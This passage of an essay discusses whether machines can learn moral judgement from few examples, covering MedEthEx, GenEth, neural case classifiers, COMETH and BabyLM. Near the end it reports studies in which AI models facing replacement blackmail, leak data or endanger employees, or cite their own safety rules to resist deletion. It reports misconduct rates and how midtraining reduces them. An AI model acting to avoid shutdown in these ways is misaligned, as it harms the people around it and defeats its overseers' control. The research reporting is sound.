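3. H is at least 1 and A is at least −2.
4. G is at least 3 and A is at least −2.

(The original clauses also include some lower bounds of −4, which exclude nothing because −4 is the lowest possible difference.) In plain words, the doctor should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Nobody had given the program this principle. It is sensible and fits Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good.

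In a case that wasn't among the four, a rabid dog has bitten a man who refuses the vaccine because he is terrified of needles. The vaccine would save him from almost certain death but wouldn't otherwise improve his life. Trying again scores +2, 0 and −1 on the three duties, and accepting his refusal scores −2, 0 and +1, so trying again minus accepting gives 4, 0 and −2. The first two clauses fail because −2 is too low for autonomy. The third is true because 4 is more than 1 and −2 just meets the minimum for autonomy, so the program advises trying again. Reversing the signs gives −4, 0 and 2, which satisfies none of the clauses, so the program doesn't also recommend accepting.

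Four cases were enough because there was little left to learn. The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, with three levels of harm, three levels of benefit, and a refusal that either is or isn't fully autonomous. The form of the clauses also builds in the assumption that a right action would still be right if it did better on one of the duties. So if a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal when the most is at stake, she should also accept one when less is. The antibiotic case alone therefore settles all nine cases with a fully autonomous refusal, and the four cases together settle 16 of the 18.

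In the two remaining cases, including the rabies case, accepting a refusal that isn't fully autonomous would allow harm without losing any benefit. The examples don't determine the answer. MedEthEx reached one because its inductive bias was to restrict as few duties as possible, so it left doing good out of the third clause. The answer looks right, but a program with another bias could have fitted the same four patients and recommended letting the man go home. Anderson and colleagues treat such extensions as provisional, and the program amends a clause if a counterexample is found.

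### What five ethicists made of it

MedEthEx started with its duties and scales in place, but its successor, GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe as a general dilemma analyser, starts with neither. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and says which action is better. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth flags the contradiction, and the ethicist has to change a verdict, add a feature or use a finer scale.

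One GenEth example is a car that has to decide whether to take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the new lane is clear. The ethicist names three features: avoiding a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. In the third case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, which adds two features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. After six cases, GenEth had a principle with five clauses. Roughly, the car should stay in its lane, avoid collisions and harm, and prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save somebody.

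The principle learned from six cases has gaps. Under it, one action is preferable to another if it does better at keeping the car in lane, whatever else it does, or if it does better at preventing imminent harm. If the driver swerves out of lane to miss a child and the automatic system would steer back, the principle makes each action preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that the principle didn't cover everything and expected more cases to refine it.

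GenEth's developers tested its principles with what they called an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 questions from four areas: driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and the MedEthEx dilemma about refused treatment. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and most of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question.

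The result is less impressive than it sounds, because about 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had trained on, and one of the five ethicists, who agreed with the program every time, had worked on the project. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers (85%), compared with about half for a coin toss. They disagreed with it most about patients refusing treatment, a topic Anderson and colleagues had chosen for MedEthEx partly because they thought biomedical ethicists agreed with each other more than other ethicists did.

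GenEth has one clear advantage over the nursery's report sorter, which relied on the word "snatched". An engineer can trace each of GenEth's verdicts to a clause and then to the cases behind that clause, and so can find out if the program is right for a bad reason.

### Does a learner need a pattern?

Both programs rest on the assumption that there is a principle to find. Moral particularists hold that moral judgement does not depend on general principles, and many of them argue that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny is often a reason to make it, but sometimes a reason to keep quiet.

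Particularists can agree with everyone else about whether an act is wrong. If a woman kills an attacker to save her own life, a believer in principles may say that killing is wrong except in self-defence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, a particularist would say that the particular features of this killing settle the matter, even when a principle gives the same verdict.

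In 2000, the philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised an objection about learning. People learn words like "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, and then apply them to new cases with a fair amount of agreement. If right acts had nothing in common except being right, the examples wouldn't help people judge new cases. So there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

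For example, if the boy with 256 possible rules about taking things had no reason to favour some rules over others, he could learn the verdicts for seven of the eight kinds of situation and still have no basis for judging the eighth.

Dancy, the best-known particularist, published a reply a year before the objection itself appeared in print. He suggested that neural networks might show how to learn right from wrong without moral principles. The rules a network uses to adjust its numbers are not about killing or promises.

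This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that learners must have principles in their heads, but the cases still need to follow a pattern. If the labels followed no pattern, a network would do no better than chance on new cases, however well it had memorised the old ones. Dancy needs a pattern that a network can learn but that doesn't amount to a set of principles, and we have to look inside a trained network to see whether it has learned one.

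### Jack, Jill and the burden

In 2013 the philosopher Marcello Guarini published such an analysis. His Moral Case Classifier is a small neural network that labels acts permissible or impermissible. In every case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, from one of six motives and with one of eight consequences. The network receives a case one phrase at a time. It is recurrent, which means that it combines each new phrase with its internal state from the previous one, giving it a kind of running memory. That state is the values of 24 "hidden" units between the input and the output. Guarini couldn't get the network to train reliably with fewer.

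He trained it on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. Training went much better when the network received a target verdict for each part of a case as it came in, instead of a single verdict at the end. Some networks could not be trained without these extra verdicts, and the rest trained faster with them. The likely reason is that a single verdict on the whole case doesn't show which phrase was responsible. If "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" has one label and the label changes when "many innocents suffer" is added, the responsible phrase is much easier to identify. Turing made a similar point about teaching by punishment alone.

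The most interesting cases come from a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up to find that kidnappers have connected your kidneys to a violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson thought it was permissible to disconnect yourself, and compared this with abortion after rape. Some critics answer that disconnecting the violinist merely allows a death, while abortion is killing. Guarini's labels followed the critics, so letting someone die to escape an imposed burden was permissible and killing someone to escape one was not. The network was trained on four cases of each kind and then classified all 33 new cases of each kind correctly by those labels.

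The network had learned more about these cases than its final outputs showed. Guarini treated the 24 hidden values as coordinates, making each case a point in a 24-dimensional space, and measured how close one case of killing to escape a burden was to the permissible cases and to the impermissible ones. He used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out each group is. In one dimension, it is the distance from a group's centre divided by the group's spread, so a point 6 units from the centre of a group with a spread of 3 counts as closer than a point 4 units from the centre of a group with a spread of 1. By this measure the case was nearer to the permissible group, although the network's output for it was "impermissible".

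Guarini thinks killing counted against an act and freedom from a burden counted in its favour, and his tests seem to support this. When he gave the network only "Jill kills Jack", it classified the act as impermissible. When he replaced "kills" with a meaningless filler and added that freedom from a burden resulted, it classified the act as permissible. Freedom from a burden has more influence in the hidden layer, but killing has more by the output.

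The distance result is weak evidence for this by itself, because Mahalanobis distance makes a widely scattered group look close to everything. Guarini describes his analysis as preliminary and isn't committed to that measure. The overall arrangement of the cases is more convincing. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents each moved a case towards the impermissible end of the axis along which the cases varied most, and self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way.

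### What the network had learned

Guarini concluded that the network was using contributory standards, which are rules that a feature counts for or against an act without settling the verdict alone. As a contributory standard, "killing is wrong" means that killing always counts against an act, though self-defence may outweigh it, whereas an exceptionless rule would make every killing wrong. How much a feature counts can vary from case to case, as long as it always counts in the same direction.

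If Guarini is right, the kind of system that Dancy offered as an example of learning without principles had learned something much like principles, without anyone programming them in. Guarini uses this against the more extreme forms of particularism. If killing-to-escape-a-burden contributed to the verdict only as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why its parts affect the verdicts in other cases so regularly. And if no feature tended to count for or against an act, a learner would have to store every case separately and couldn't judge a new one. Judging by resemblance to stored cases doesn't avoid the problem, because the learner still needs a way to determine which resemblances matter. It can also be slow. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (2015) describes a program, MoralDM, that compared each new case with every known one, which is unworkable with as many cases as a person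 remembers.

Dancy's own view is more moderate. He accepts that features have a default direction, but thinks circumstances can cancel or reverse it. Guarini answers with the case of a man stuck in the mouth of a cave, blocking the way out for many people behind him. In one version they can save themselves only by killing him. In another they have to wound him badly, and in a third they only need to ask him to wriggle. Even people who think all three acts are permissible will probably find the killing more like the wounding than like the request. That makes sense if killing still counts against the act when the need to save the others outweighs it. If that need had cancelled the weight of the killing, the killing should seem much more like the request.

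The cave persuades me less than the network about learning, and the network persuades hardly at all about morality.

Guarini chose the labels, and somebody who believes that killing always counts against an act will tend to label cases accordingly. A network trained on those labels would learn to reflect that belief whether or not it was true. The two philosophers also disagree about little by this point. Both accept that a consideration can usually count for or against an act, but they differ over whether anyone could write a manageable list of the conditions in which it does. Guarini doesn't claim that his network settles this disagreement.

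### Can anyone write it down?

John McDowell, another philosopher who has influenced particularists, gave a different reason for doubting that principles can capture moral judgement. He argued that a virtuous person knows what to do by being "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way". If someone wrote down everything such a person knows as a set of rules, a case would eventually come up where applying the rules mechanically was clearly wrong. Philosophers call this the uncodifiability of virtue.

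McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6 has to understand what counts as going on in the same way. A second rule explaining how to apply the first would raise the same question. MedEthEx's principle has an obvious gap of this kind. It depends on whether a refusal is fully autonomous, but its four clauses don't help in deciding whether a man who has resigned himself to life as an outcast is depressed or has simply made up his mind.

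One answer is that morality could follow rules even if people just "see" what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar is a system of rules. Some believers in principles add that moral skill would be impossible unless a finite number of considerations interacted in regular ways. Another answer is that Wittgenstein's point applies to every concept, so it gives no special reason to think that morality can't be codified. It also gives no special reason to think that machines can't learn morality, since they have learned to recognise faces without anyone writing down what a face looks like.

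A principle could also exist but be too long for people to use. Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with. A principle that filled a thousand encyclopedia volumes would not be surveyable, but a computer might be able to use it. Guarini points out that one version of the Debian operating system had over 200 million lines of code, which would fill about that many volumes in print. MedEthEx's principle is surveyable, as he notes, but it covers a very limited area.

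So uncodifiability is a bigger problem for programs like MedEthEx, which produce a principle that people can read, than for neural networks. But nobody can check a neural network's principle by reading it. If McDowell is right, people would have to assess the network's verdicts case by case, using the same trained judgement that it was supposed to replace.

### From ethicists to a survey

More recent work uses ordinary people instead of the ethicists, and plain descriptions instead of the scores. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, wrote 300 one-line scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. Each of 101 participants responded to a sixth of the scenarios with blame, support or a neutral answer, so each scenario got about 17 responses.

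Their system, COMETH, uses a language model to identify the action in each scenario, and groups scenarios with the same action. It then sorts the scenarios for each action into "contexts" by how people's responses were divided. To compare a scenario with a context, it takes the proportion *p* of people who gave each answer to the scenario and the corresponding proportion *q* for the context, and adds up *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over the three answers. The result is zero if the proportions are identical and grows as they diverge. If the closest context scores below 0.12, the scenario joins it. Otherwise the scenario starts a new context.

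In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 59% of participants supported him, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. The averages for the closest context were 59%, 33% and 8%, a divergence of about 0.06, so the scenario belongs to that context.

To predict responses to new scenarios, COMETH has the language model list features that the scenarios in each context share, such as "late at night", and mark which scenarios have them. It learns a weight for each feature, uses the weights to assign a new scenario to a context, and predicts the most common response in that context. For each action, Morlat and colleagues tested this by holding back two of the 50 scenarios at a time and learning the weights from the other 48. The lists of features seem to have come from all 50, which would have made the test somewhat easier.

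Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority response about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the same language models when asked directly. Their detailed results make the gain look smaller. Two of the three models often failed to give one of the permitted answers. The largest, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, always gave one, and scored 44 to 46% alone and 57 to 63% with COMETH. All three were much weaker than the strongest models available now, so the comparison is little evidence of how those would do.

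The averages also combine very different scores for different actions. With the Qwen model, COMETH scored at least 90% on killing to protect but only 26 to 36% on lying out of self-interest, about what random guessing among three answers would achieve. It did worse than the model alone on both kinds of lying. Perhaps the features that matter in a lie, such as what the liar owes the other person, are harder to list than those that matter in a killing, such as an attacker or a weapon.

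### Who picked out the features?

Nearly all of this work is open to the objection that people had done the hardest part before the learning began. MedEthEx received three numbers for each action. Whoever worked them out had already noticed that the man was afraid of needles, decided that his fear made the refusal less than fully autonomous, and left out details such as his age, job and clothes. Of the five abilities that Kilov and colleagues count as moral competence, MedEthEx had learned something about weighing the features of a case but not how to identify them.

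The scores also contain moral judgements, since whether a decision is fully autonomous is partly a moral question. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* points out that if "murder" means wrongful killing, then "murder is wrong" is true but trivial. MedEthEx's principle isn't trivial, because it ranks duties that can conflict. But some particularists accept principles that connect one moral concept with another, so they could accept MedEthEx's principle and still deny that any principle leads from the non-moral facts of a case to a verdict.

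Guarini raises the same problem about his own network. Suppose that Jack rapes Jill and Huey enslaves Dewey. The two descriptions share no features that the network could use, yet a person can see that both acts violate autonomy. Somebody who has just learned the concept of autonomy may suddenly see old cases differently. The network would need new descriptions of its cases, supplied by something else, and more training.

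Picking out features and weighing them are different tasks, and the early programs attempted only the second. Children also need help with the first, since adults draw their attention to many features. The useful question is whether a machine can get its features from a source other than a hand-made list.

COMETH provides some evidence that a machine can learn moral principles from a few dozen cases. Morlat and colleagues also ran the system with features they had assigned by hand when writing the scenarios. It matched the majority 59% of the time on average, no better than with features from the language models. For killing to protect, it matched the majority only 44% of the time with the hand-assigned features, compared with 82 to 94% with those from the models. The features were not enough without the human responses. When Morlat and colleagues skipped the step that learns the weights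 from those responses, the averages fell to between 17 and 40%.

But the language models sometimes picked out features that were not in the case descriptions. In the farmer's case, the list includes "armed attacker", although the description mentions only a stranger walking towards a barn. In the case of a father who steals food for his starving children, a model marked the theft as happening during a disaster and as being from neighbours, from warehouses and from a cafeteria. COMETH still put the farmer's case in the right context, so it can meet the verdict standard on a case while relying on a made-up fact.

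The reply also implies that COMETH drew on more than a few dozen cases. It learned its weights from 48 scenarios per action, but the models that supplied its features had already trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it by people describing, excusing and condemning what others do.

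## Is a language model's experience limited in the way a child's is?

The language models that picked out COMETH's features were trained on more language than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime. Children are the best evidence that a learner can acquire moral judgement from modest experience, so it matters how their experience compares with a language model's in both kind and amount.

### Two word counts

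Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by age five, according to an estimate in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). The psychologist Michael Frank uses a wider range in the code for a figure he published in 2024. He assumes 100,000 to 1 million words a month, or 6 to 60 million by age five, and his upper limit adds 250,000 words a week for reading after that age.

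*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) notes that a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is 150,000 tokens for each of the child's words, which fits Frank's (2023) estimate of a gap of four or five orders of magnitude in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. Llama 3 dates from 2024, but *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) still gives trillions of words as typical.

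Only some of what a child hears concerns right and wrong. Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, searched about a million recorded utterances by English-speaking children aged one to six and their caretakers. About 31,000 of the utterances, or roughly 3%, contained a word from a dictionary of moral terms. If the same share holds for everything a child hears, and sentences average seven words, a child who hears 2 million words a year hears about two dozen such sentences a day.

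Many of these sentences are only faintly moral, because the dictionary includes words like "help", "clean" and "food". But a parent who says "sweetheart one's enough" is teaching something about fairness without using a moral word. Ramezani and colleagues used software to look for cases like this, and it classified another 200,000 sentences as moral. They treat that number with caution, since the software had learned from sentences that did contain dictionary words.

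The range of moral topics is narrow too. Care and harm made up more than 95% of the moral language of one-year-olds. Fairness and cheating passed 10% by the age of six, but loyalty and betrayal never rose above 2%. Caretakers talked more about fairness, while children talked more about cheating.

Even if only one token in a thousand came from a discussion of how people should behave, Llama 3 would have trained on 15 billion such tokens, 150 times the number of words a 13-year-old has encountered on all subjects.

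### Reading about other people's trucks

The boy who grabbed the truck made the other child cry, and his father told him off. The next day he could ask first and see what happened. Pretraining has no counterpart to this. When a model learns to predict a story about a stolen truck, nobody in the story responds to anything the model did, and it can't try asking first to see whether they respond differently.

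A model in pretraining gets far more feedback than a child, but all of it is about which words come next. If a bully writes that he hit a boy "and he deserved it", a model that predicts those words is scored the same whether or not the boy deserved it. Writers also choose what to write about. Hardly anyone reports walking past an unlocked bicycle without stealing it, so the text is a poor guide to how often people behave decently.

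Text covers many moral cases that a child is unlikely to encounter, such as quarrels over wills, wars and medical treatment, from many countries and centuries. It also contains far more explanation than parents usually give. While a child's moral experience is limited in the number and range of cases, a pretrained model's is limited mainly because it is all second-hand. Later stages of training do add feedback on the model's own answers.

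### What a child's ration of words can teach

Researchers can remove the difference in quantity by giving a model no more text than a child gets. Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to train the best model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The standard collection mixes speech to children with children's stories, film subtitles, adult conversation and simple encyclopedia articles. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the organisers released a cleaned version for the fourth round, in 2026, because the old one contained racist and sexualised text.

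*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the 32 entries came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But the entries fell short of people on language understanding, and they did little better than guessing on basic knowledge of the world. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models trained on recordings of individual children's surroundings. As the data grew, these models improved acceptably on grammar but less on meaning and world knowledge.

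Charpentier and colleagues also found that models trained on 100 million words could not reliably learn from examples in the prompt. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. If that holds generally, a language model must train on more text than a child could hear before it can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

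Moral judgement needs more than grammar. For example, whether a boy who takes a truck is stealing may depend on whether he thinks it is his. *BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) gave two BabyLM models 19 kinds of reasoning problem from child psychology, with 11 questions of each kind. The model trained on 10 million words got 52% right overall, and the one trained on 100 million got 54%. On a classic test of whether a child understands that somebody else has a false belief, which four-year-olds often pass, each model got 7 of 11. On another version, the first model got 4 and the second got 7. More text didn't always help, and on one test of causal reasoning the first model got 9 of 11 and the second got 2.

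Direct tests of such models' moral judgement are rare, and the BabyLM Challenge's tasks include none. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) ran one in *Mini Minds*, using ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios with human verdicts. They trained two small models on 10 million words each, then gave one, Zlata, 15 examples of each of the five ETHICS tasks. It scored between 50 and 53% on four of them, about what guessing would achieve, and 72% on the fifth, which is to judge whether a character trait fits a description of someone's behaviour. The 72% is hard to interpret, because if most of the suggested traits are wrong, a model can do well by usually answering no.

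The other model, Bebeshka, scored between 65 and 74% on the four tasks it was tested on, but only after fine-tuning on each of them, so we can't tell much from these results about what it had learned from a child-sized amount of text. Proskurina and colleagues say their small models generally beat larger ones, including GPT-3, on these tasks. But GPT-3's listed scores include 15% on yes-or-no questions, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the larger models' answers were almost certainly marked by a stricter rule.

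An experiment by Ramezani and colleagues comes closer to isolating what the extra text contributes. They trained simple programs on the moral sentences in children's speech, then tested whether the programs could identify which tweets, Reddit comments and everyday rules of thumb were about morality. The programs represented each word by numbers learned from the words that appear near it. They were right 49 to 54% of the time when those numbers came only from the family recordings, and 54 to 63% of the time when the numbers came from large collections of adult text and the moral sentences stayed the same. Recognising a moral topic is much easier than judging a case, yet the children's moral sentences were of little use to the programs whose numbers came only from the family recordings.

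### Moral labels without a teacher

If pretraining on a large body of text teaches a model something about morality, researchers should be able to extract that knowledge without further training. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) offered early evidence for this. It described a "moral direction" in the internal representations of the language model BERT that could be used to score phrases as things one should or shouldn't do.

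In January 2026, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) went further in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They took four pretrained models that had not been through any later training and had them label moral claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", as true or false. The method, called Internal Coherence Maximization, uses no human labels. It starts by labelling a few claims at random, then adds and changes labels in search of a high score. In outline, the score is

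sum of log P(label | its claim and all the other labelled claims) − a penalty for contradictions

The probabilities come from the pretrained model. Suppose there are ten claims. If the labels follow a pattern the model recognises, it might give each label a probability of 0.9 given the other nine, and the logarithms add up to about −1.1. If the labels are random, it might give each one 0.5, for a total of about −6.9. The search keeps any change that raises the score. It occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, so it doesn't get stuck.

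Alizadeh and colleagues compared the resulting labels with human ones. On 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced judgements about everyday conduct, all four models reached at least 81%. Asked directly, the smaller Llama model had done barely better than chance. On ETHICS, its scores can be set beside those of Zlata:

| ETHICS task | Zlata, 15 labelled examples | Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | Llama 3.1 8B, coherence method |
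|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 53% | 65% | 86% |
| Duties (deontology) | 50% | about 58% | about 80% |
| Justice | 51% | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarianism | 50% | 52% | 60% |

The Llama model, which had trained on trillions of tokens, did much better with no labelled examples than the child-scale model, Zlata, did with 15. The comparison is rough because Llama also has about 120 times as many parameters and the test samples differed.

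The coherence method gives the model no new information about what is right, so most of the improvement must come from what the model had already learned. It also works only when the concept already stands out in the pretrained model. Human labels added surprisingly little. Three of the four models did slightly better on the Norm Bank after fine-tuning on their own labels than on human ones, and the two performed about equally on most ETHICS tasks. This suggests that human moral examples mainly show a pretrained model which of the things it has learned to use, which may be why small sets work so well.

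There are two reasons to be cautious about the numbers. ETHICS has been public since 2020, so the models may have seen some of its cases, along with their verdicts, during pretraining. I suspect they did, because one small model scored 96% on commonsense morality. Coherence also doesn't show that the labels track morality, because labels that tracked what sounds respectable would predict each other well too. At best, the result shows that the models had learned which verdicts people tend to give, which meets the verdict standard but not the reasons standard.

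In another test, the models judged statements that applied 38 human rights to 213 groups of people. They were wrong about 12% of the time when asked directly and 4% with the coherence method. Alizadeh and colleagues count these errors as social bias, but some may instead reflect how people are actually treated. A model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country could simply be describing North Korea. All the models did better when the statements said that people *should* have the right.

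### Is pretraining the machine's evolution?

Defenders of the comparison with children can accept all of this and still argue that only fine-tuning should be compared with childhood. Lake and colleagues allowed that evolution could count as part of a person's training, and thousands of years of culture have shaped what a child's parents say. Pretraining could be the machine's equivalent of both. If so, the machine may learn faster than the child.

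This is partly right, because it would be unfair to demand that a machine start as a blank slate when no human does. Frank lists the concepts children already have as one possible explanation for how they learn from so few words. A little innate structure could also greatly reduce the data a learner needs, as the built-in concern for other people does in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model.

But evolution can't have handed down anything like the content of a pretrained model. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and it has to encode the body as well. The fair comparison is with the trained model rather than with its training text, because the model is all that remains of the text after pretraining. The smaller Llama model takes up about 16 gigabytes, only about twenty times as much as the genome.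 They differ more in what they contain. Even nativists like Mikhail credit newborns only with abstract principles about harm and intention, not with views on specific questions such as how much notice to give an employer.

Culture does contain such views, which is why the defence relies on it. But a child gets culture from people, and his 100 million words already include his grandmother's stories and his father's scoldings. Assigning culture to the machine's pretraining therefore counts it as experience for the child but not for the machine.

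A defender might answer that "we don't take things from people" sums up the experience of many generations, none of which appears in the child's word count. This is a good point, and BabyLM has tried something similar by letting entrants use a large model as a teacher. The words the teacher addresses to the small model count towards the limit, but the text the teacher learned from does not. So far this has not helped much. According to Gul and colleagues, no model trained with a teacher in the third round beat the best model trained on text alone. However, the winning teacher graded stories for coherence, readability and creativity, which is very different from bringing up a child.

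The most serious problem for the defence is that the pretraining text already contains moral verdicts. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, which gave children no moral verdicts, so they had to get them from somewhere else. A language model's pretraining text can include Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe something they did and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The longer scenarios in ETHICS come from that forum. Much of what a child has to learn is therefore available to the model before the stage of training that is compared to childhood.

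The model still has to do more than look up answers, because its training text contains defences of slavery as well as attacks on it, and it must generalise to cases that nobody has posted. Children hear plenty of finished verdicts too, but they hear them during the years that the defence compares with fine-tuning, whereas the model gets most of its verdicts before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning a language model is more like training a well-read adult who has just started work at a nursery than like teaching a child. She may need only three or four corrections to learn how the staff handle biting, and she will probably apply them sensibly to scratching. This doesn't show that a person can learn right from wrong from four corrections, because she already knew a lot about it when she started.

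## What decides which lesson a learner draws from a few examples?

A learner with no idea what the nursery staff might mean by their corrections would learn nothing from them, whether there were four or four million. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used a made-up colour in the 1950s to show why.

### Grue

Goodman called a thing "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain time and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. If that time is midnight tonight, every emerald examined so far has been grue as well as green. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that the first emerald mined tomorrow will be blue.

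The same can be done with moral rules. Suppose the boy who grabbed the truck turns five tomorrow. Every scolding he has had for taking a toy fits the rule that taking other children's toys is wrong. It also fits the rule that taking them is wrong until one's fifth birthday and fine from then on.

More scoldings wouldn't help the learner choose between the two rules. Both forbid exactly the same acts until tomorrow, so each scolding so far is equally probable under either rule, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. The size principle doesn't help either, and if applied carelessly it would favour the birthday rule because that rule forbids less.

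How simple a rule looks depends on the concepts the learner starts with. Most people would call the birthday rule more complicated because it mentions a date, but Goodman had a reply to this. Let "bleen" mean blue if somebody examines the thing before midnight, and green if nobody does. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before midnight and bleen otherwise, so green would seem odd to them. Ruling out rules that mention dates wouldn't work anyway, since children do gain permissions on their birthdays, and a nursery can make all toys common property from Monday.

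Goodman's own answer was to prefer words that people have already used in many predictions. He called these words "entrenched". This requires the learner to have a past, and a language model has one in its pretraining, which makes some concepts much more available to it than others. A learner with no inductive bias would have no reason to expect the boy's sixth year to resemble his fifth.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the rewards didn't distinguish seeking the coin from running to the right, and the program learned to run to the right.

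### Two models and some cheese

If the examples support more than one lesson, a developer might try to choose the bias that decides which one the model learns. AI companies often write a document, known as a Model Spec or a constitution, that describes how their model should behave, and then fine-tune the model on demonstrations of that behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on many synthetic documents that explain what the spec requires and why.

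To illustrate the method, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same chats, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap, because it is American, or just because they like it. Before the chats, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by a belief in affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a love of American things. After the chats, the first copy preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, and mentioning both together wasn't enough.

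A sceptic could say that the chats about cheese did very little. A model trained on thousands of documents praising American things may well become more pro-American without them. Li and colleagues found that copies trained only on the documents generalised less well than copies trained on both, but that could happen if the two effects simply add up. Suppose the documents alone raise pro-American answers by 20 points and the chats alone by 5. Training on both should then raise them by 25, and only a larger rise would show that the documents had changed what the model learned from the chats.

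Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) made this calculation for six models and both values in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Of the twelve results, six were clearly above zero, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the extra effect for America but not for affordability. The reproduction was approximate because some of the original data were not public, but it suggests that an explanation can determine what a model learns from an ambiguous example, though not reliably.

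### From cheese to blackmail

The method did better on a more serious problem. In tests for agentic misalignment, a model working as a company's email assistant discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can then prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. The demonstrations Li and colleagues used for fine-tuning were single exchanges with a user, so these tests were very different from the fine-tuning data.

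Their spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Li and colleagues compared their method with a version of deliberative alignment, a rival method that fine-tunes the model on demonstrations with the reasoning written out. The figures are average rates of misconduct:

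| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning (rival method) | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

These results replicated better than the cheese results. Baines and colleagues reran the tests on the models that Li and colleagues had released, and got 3% and 11% for the last row and the same figures as before for the rival method.

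The documents also greatly reduced the number of demonstrations the models needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to do equally well. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations didn't include reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. However, the models could learn from few examples because they had also trained on a lot of text about what the examples meant. The 41 million tokens are about 30 million words, which is near the top of one estimate of what a child hears by the age of five.

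The gap can also close with enough demonstrations that include reasoning. Qwen3 then got close to zero misconduct without the documents, and the tests became too easy to show a difference between the methods. The written-out reasoning presumably supplied some of the same information as the documents, because more demonstrations could not have achieved this if they had been as ambiguous as the cheese example.

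### Reasons or more rules?

An explanation takes up space that a developer could use for more rules. To test which use of the space works better, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated the rules and what they required. The second added the reasons for each rule. The third was as long as the second, but divided each rule into many subrules instead of giving reasons. Reasons and subrules both reduced misconduct compared with the first spec.

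They differed more in how well they kept the models from misusing the rules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes cited their own safety rules to justify doing harm. The Decoder gives the example of a model that treats its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. Qwen2.5 misused its rules in this sort of way 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

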